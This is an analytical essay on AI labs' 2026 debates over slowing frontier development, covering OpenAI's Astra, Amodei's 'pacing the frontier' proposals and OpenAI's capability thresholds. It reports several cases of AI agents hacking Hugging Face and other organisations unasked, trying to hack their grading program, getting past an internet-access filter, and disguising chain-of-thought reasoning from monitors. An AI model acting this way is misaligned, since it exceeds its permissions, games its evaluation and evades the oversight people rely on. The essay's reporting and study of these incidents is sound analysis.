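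Withholding models therefore exposes the public to some of the sudden change that OpenAI's iterative deployment was meant to avoid. I suspect the best available compromise is to release a weaker or more restricted version, as OpenAI did with Astra, because people can then get used to most of what a model does without being able to use it to attack targets such as a power grid.

Access to the same model wouldn't entirely close the gap between labs and ordinary customers. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by thezvi, estimates very loosely that labs use their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as those customers do. Someone who asks one agent to fix a program learns little about what thousands of agents could do on a research problem.

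Anthropic also kept much of the evidence about its pace private. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially harmful and would show other developers how to go faster. Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022 for a similar reason. The reason is fair, but the secrecy leaves governments preparing for a takeoff whose main causes they can't examine.

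### Whether labs used the time for safety

The case for giving up time early on depends on later time, when models are stronger, being more useful for safety. In 2026, researchers did learn things from strong models that they probably couldn't have learned from weaker ones, but some of what they learned was that existing safeguards were failing.

Labs read a reasoning model's written steps, its "chain of thought", to check what it is trying to do. According to Kahn, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay that advanced models such as Astra can manipulate this text, and that models can sometimes complete complicated tasks without writing any steps. Labs can therefore rely less and less on reading the chain of thought.

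This partly supports Hadshar and Lintz, because researchers in 2020 could have guessed that a model might learn to disguise its reasoning but couldn't have tested this guess on a model able to do so. It also weakens their hope that each generation of AI can help make the next one safe, because that plan requires people to check the helpers' work. If a lab asks Astra to examine its successor but can't tell whether Astra's reasoning is honest, the lab is less able to supervise that work.

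OpenAI responded to the attack on Hugging Face by tightening its research environments and extending its monitoring. It also began to require stronger evidence that a model was behaving well throughout training, rather than mostly at the end. This is roughly what supporters of a slow takeoff hoped would happen after a frightening but limited accident.

Restricting one model barely reduced total computing use, though. On 7 August OpenAI moved Astra into more secure research environments, and over the following week the computing power for Astra-class experiments fell by 59 percent. Other models took up about 85 percent of what Astra had given up. By those figures, total use in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI concluded that computing power will naturally shift to other uses when a lab restricts one. A lab that wants to spend late time on safety therefore has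 to decide to do so, because slowing down its riskiest model won't be enough.

Rodriguez points out that when AI speeds up work on the next model, people also have less time to check it before it starts helping to build the one after. If a lab used to take six months to get from one level of capability to the next, with two of them spent on testing, doubling the pace would leave three months, and the same tests would take up most of that time. Similarly, if Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code and spend the same time reviewing it, each line gets an eighth of the attention.

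AI could make up for this by speeding up safety work too. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for building an automated researcher, which could work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI. If AI doubles the speed of both safety and capability research, their relative pace stays the same, and if it speeds up safety research more, moving faster could even be an advantage.

AI will probably speed up capabilities research more than alignment research at first. METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks, where a computer can often check whether an answer is right. Raising a model's benchmark score is one such task. Making sure that a model won't deceive anyone is harder to check, because a deceptive model may give the same answers as an honest one during a test. AI may soon be very good at alignment work that is easy to score, such as finding prompts that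 break a model's safeguards, but the rest will depend on human judgement for longer.

OpenAI wrote that it can't assume safety will keep up, that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, and that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. It added that the benefits of automated research don't necessarily justify pursuing rapid self-improvement.

Pachocki nevertheless said the best reason he saw for training much smarter models quickly was "the need to build defensive systems". Kahn finds this circular because it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. It isn't quite circular if other developers will build dangerous systems anyway, because a defender with weaker AI may then lose. But if every developer credibly slowed down, there would be less to defend against, and most of the reason to hurry would disappear. Altman, by contrast, thought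 an early AGI could be safer even without an attacker to worry about.

Altman also wrote in 2023 that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress has to rise. *Research acceleration* includes figures for spending on agents, the hours they ran, the number of experiments and how often tasks succeeded, but none for how quickly alignment is improving. The closest is a note that most of the computing power for Astra-class experiments between 20 July and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements. That measures effort rather than results, and covers a period of less than three weeks following a serious accident.

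A better measure might be how often monitors catch a model that researchers have told to misbehave in secret. If they caught 95 percent of attempts by one model and 85 percent by the next, safety would be falling behind, no matter how much the lab spent on it. Pachocki gave no such figures, but his account of chain-of-thought monitoring suggests that the ratio was going down, at least in this area.

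## The labs' calls to slow down, July to December 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman publicly agreed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that safety researchers could do far more with an extra year now than in 2023. Hadshar and Lintz had set out the case for reaching AGI sooner using almost the same premise, that time later in AI development is worth more than time earlier on.

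### The attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's pauses

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Nobody had asked for the attack, which had nothing to do with the agents' task. According to Amodei, agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them.

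The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but other labs had similar problems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. A Meta model hacked another company during a security test. Google's Gemini got into three companies in May, and Google disclosed this in September after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

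OpenAI then paused some of its training twice. In August, according to Axios, it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. In September, it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the September pause was for safety and security work.

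These pauses were more costly than holding back a release, because a lab that stops training has no new model to use internally.

### Pachocki's call for slowdowns

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, the day the company announced its automated research intern. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* quotes his belief that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped and expected that voluntary slowdowns would become more common until the labs had shared safety standards.

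Pachocki believed that AI should advance as quickly as confidence in its safety allows. In *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, Kumari (2026) reports that he wanted labs to keep building stronger systems while improving alignment, monitoring and human oversight, and to coordinate a slowdown when they needed time to become confident. He thought the labs' voluntary safety rules might eventually have to become mandatory, with outside auditors, governments or international bodies involved.

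Safe Superintelligence had adopted much the same principle in 2024. The weakness in both cases is that the lab has to judge its own confidence, and it may become confident more easily when a rival is about to overtake it.

In *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz (2026) takes Pachocki to mean that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but also needs international coordination. That would be a firmer commitment than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, which requires no delay in a close race with a careless rival. But Pachocki made the commitment in an essay, and OpenAI's formal rules, last updated in April 2025, include a competitor clause.

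### Amodei's three steps

Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned than OpenAI's, could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

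In 2023, Scott Alexander thought five months' warning might not be enough. Amodei's estimate isn't much longer, although it concerns a botnet, which is far less capable than superintelligence.

He called his goal "pacing the frontier", which is also the name of an open letter by AI company employees that he linked to. Labs would go on training models and making technical progress, but they would take long enough over each model to align and safeguard it, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps, which the labs and governments needn't take strictly in order:

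1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
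3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that everyone is complying.

The evaluators would also let each company check that its rivals were keeping to any agreement on pace. As a precedent, Amodei cited banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

### The 2023 premise as an argument for delay

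Amodei thought slowing down had made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because researchers wouldn't have known what to do with the time. Those models couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He wrote that slowing down to work on their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By contrast, he thought researchers could learn a great deal about how AI goes wrong from the models of 2026. He believed that another year or two before models became critically capable would greatly reduce the risk, provided labs spent it on alignment.

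Hadshar and Lintz used this premise to justify giving up early months in the hope of gaining late ones. Amodei's use of it is much easier to defend, because he argues for adding late months without anyone having to give up anything in advance. His argument works just as well for someone who thinks AGI is coming too soon.

His view of 2023 also doesn't support hurrying that year. If those early months were nearly worthless, a lab lost little by giving them up, but it didn't necessarily gain anything.

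Amodei probably undervalues the early months too. Alignment researchers already had plenty to do in 2023, and Anthropic had kept its first Claude for safety research in 2022, which suggests it found even early models useful for that work. A slower pace would also have given legislators time to write rules and evaluators time to gain experience. Amodei argued in 2026 that society needed more time for public debate, and the public could have started debating AI before the models were very strong.

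Gaining a year or two would also require a large slowdown. Suppose the critical level is the dangerous swarm that Amodei thought might be possible within 6 to 12 months. If it is 12 months away at the current pace, labs would have to advance at half that pace to gain one year and a third of it to gain two. If it is 6 months away, they would have to advance at a third of the current pace to gain one year and a fifth of it to gain two. Even if every lab had doubled its pace, as Anthropic had, returning to the old pace would gain only 6 to 12 months.

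### Responses from other labs and governments

Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*, and he supported giving outside evaluators access to AI systems. Musk posted that Amodei was right, consistent with his own 2023 claim that he would pause if he could. Zuckerberg disagreed, and ETV Bharat reported that he implied the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns.

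Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four frontier models released in Google's Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. The releases don't show how fast Google was training, since some of the models may have been finished months earlier. But releasing models this often didn't reflect Hassabis's preference for keeping AI in the lab longer.

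The US government supported some of the safeguards but not a slower pace. Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A few days later he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) counted the accord as support for measures similar to embedding evaluators, and welcomed a new hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other.

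A hotline is much less than an agreement on speed, and some Chinese commentators were hostile to such an agreement. Huxiu's commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), roughly "We mustn't let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us", accuses Pachocki of contradicting himself, because he wanted everyone to slow down but also thought OpenAI needed stronger models for defence. It expects the stronger models but not the slowdown. It argues that a country that is behind will never catch up if it slows down, and that international standards and audits would fix the current leaders' position in law. It advises China to keep its own pace and to develop safety as a capability rather than use it as a brake.

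The objection is serious for Amodei's third step, though it wasn't a statement of Chinese government policy. If the United States is 6 to 12 months ahead and both countries halve their pace, China stays behind for longer. It would presumably want something in return. The obvious offer is better access to American chips, but Amodei wants to keep the export controls on them.

### Part 2 and the proposed speed limit

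In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei denied that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He gave recruitment as an example of how it works. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down. He wrote that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

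Amodei also admitted "a real tension" in the strategy. A company has more influence over others when it is in the lead, but leading also speeds up the field. He thought that Anthropic had handled this tension imperfectly but that its record justified the strategy. Matuschak had criticised *Core views* in 2023 for leaving out this sort of problem.

Mowshowitz was less forgiving in his reply to Part 2. He thinks Anthropic is racing to superintelligence as well as to the top, and that this encourages other companies to do both. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think their spread makes up for the extra speed. Amodei had conceded in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and still have some influence over other companies.

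Amodei proposed five elements for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, independent testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Pacing would let regulators block the training or deployment of a model that reached a dangerous level of capability without matching improvements in safety. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, the rules would also cover advanced models that companies use only internally.

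The speed limit would require a lab to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build a more capable successor, and a government agency could extend the wait. Amodei called full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He thought it wasn't yet possible but might be soon. Anthropic was trying out its own 14-day wait, which exempted safety work.

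Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits because researchers keep using the previous model during the wait, which slows their work. If the new model would have made them 50 percent faster, they do only as much research in 60 days with the old model as they would have done in 40 days with the new one, so the lab loses 20 days. The table shows how many days a lab would lose per model.

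| How much the new model would speed up research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 50 percent | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 100 percent | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

The wait slows a lab's research only slightly when AI contributes little to it, and more as AI contributes more. It also limits how quickly models could build their successors. If each generation has to wait before working on the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. Even four could be dangerous if each were far stronger than the last, so the agency's power to extend the wait may matter more than its initial length.

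The exemption for safety research will be hard to police. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as alignment research and helped make chatbots good enough to sell. A lab could let its new model work on similar methods during the wait, honestly call this safety work, and still end up with a more capable successor.

### How much Anthropic slowed down

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay would last at least six weeks so that the company could tighten its security and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay, and that he would extend it if the company hadn't made enough progress by January.

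Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models, limited internal use of another while testing continued, and moved technical staff into safety and security work. Its smaller research projects carried on.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. At its doubled pace, Anthropic makes about as much progress in six weeks as it made in three months a year earlier.

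But Anthropic may make up much of the delay, because a small compute overhang can build up while pretraining is delayed. At the growth rates used earlier for algorithms and a lab's stock of chips, a training run that started six weeks late would have about 24 percent more effective compute, which would make up for about four of the six weeks. Moving researchers to safety work would reduce the time recovered, so the net delay is probably between two and six weeks.

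An overhang this small isn't dangerous. The security work alone may also justify the delay, because anyone who stole the model wouldn't be bound by Anthropic's safeguards. But the delay is only a very small part of the year or two that Amodei wanted.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI published a proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control of the future, and they asked other leading developers to make the same commitment.

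A News traces the plan to an essay Pachocki published on 22 November. He wanted developers to agree on measures of AI progress, with thresholds on each, and on how much their monitoring had to improve before anyone crossed each threshold. OpenAI suggested starting with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If the labs set a threshold at 3, a lab that expected its next model to score 2.9 would first have to show that it could reliably monitor such a model.

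Labs can measure perplexity during training, so they could notice they were approaching a threshold before crossing it. But two models with the same perplexity can have very different abilities, because later training teaches a model to reason and use tools. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration since 2024 to reasoning models, and a limit based on perplexity alone might have missed much of it. OpenAI proposed using other tests as well. It also decided to publish its own progress on perplexity, which gives competitors some information they might want.

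OpenAI said it wanted common standards because its September pause had been costly and rivals could have gained ground while it waited. With shared thresholds, a careful lab wouldn't have to fall behind. OpenAI was therefore partly seeking a credible agreement that would let it be more cautious, although it hadn't offered such a deal in its 2025 framework.

### Objections from critics

Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November, after the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion. They rose 15.9 percent on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that the announcement was good publicity and impossible to check. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and Anthropic alone would decide when it had done enough safety work to start. Meanwhile, Anthropic had kept releasing products as usual.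 It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more models ten days before the listing.

The blog post also points out that Anthropic had already told investors about the delay on 26 October, when it said it had put off pretraining a model for more than a month and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. This is better evidence for Anthropic than against it, because a company that had invented a delay to impress people would be unlikely to mention it first in a list of risks to investors, where a false statement could get it into legal trouble. Even the blog post accepts that something was really delayed. The share price isn't good evidence of a motive either, since index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

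Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected to giving regulators so much power. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also feared that established labs would write rules only companies with large legal teams could follow, keeping newcomers out.

That is a real danger with any licensing system, but some of Amodei's requests would burden Anthropic. He wanted states to be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and he wanted AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had followed the rules. A company that mainly wanted protection would more likely ask for a single weak federal law and immunity from lawsuits.

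Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei on both of those points but worried that the other rules would be too weak, because a lab could write a risk report that satisfied the law without revealing much, and outside tests achieve little if nobody can act on the results. He also thought the labs hadn't quite kept their promise to give evaluators the same access as employees, because they had trade secrets to protect and found full access expensive and annoying. If he is right, the step that Anthropic could take alone is already falling short, and the steps that need other companies and countries depend on that step.

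Some people want AI development to stop. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that advanced AI would outcompete humanity and kill everyone, and that letting development continue was like playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. For someone with that view, a 90-day wait between models only delays the disaster a little. The forecasters who run the blog propose something more moderate. They think the US government could already require American companies to pace their work, and could set this up quickly.

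Amodei still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believed that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that it can be safe. Mowshowitz repeated Scott Alexander's request that Amodei say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone. Mowshowitz suspected that Amodei wouldn't.

The question matters because only the first of Amodei's reasons depends on rivals. If China and every other developer credibly stopped, the benefits would still give him a reason to continue. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he wrote that he feels the urgency personally. That is a good reason to want AI soon, but it is a reason to accept some risk for the benefits, and it doesn't make earlier AI any safer.

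### Whether the labs reversed the 2023 view

Altman could reasonably claim to be following his original plan, which already included a coordinated slowdown at critical junctures. OpenAI's thresholds are a more detailed version of that idea. On 30 November he still said he loved technological acceleration, though he loved people more.

Anthropic never argued that an early AGI would be safer, so Amodei had no such view to reverse. In 2026 he went from accepting the industry's pace to opposing it, while keeping Anthropic in the race.

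Altman foresaw a slowdown that was supposed to be easier to arrange if AGI came early. By late 2026 timelines did look short, but progress at Anthropic, at least, had sped up. Short timelines hadn't brought a slow takeoff, and the two labs asking most loudly for a slower pace were now trying to impose one through common rules that would hold the others back.

Hurrying had not given any lab the two-year lead that Alexander imagined a careful lab building. A lab that is only a few months ahead can keep its lead through a six-week delay, but not through the year or two Amodei wants unless its rivals slow down too.
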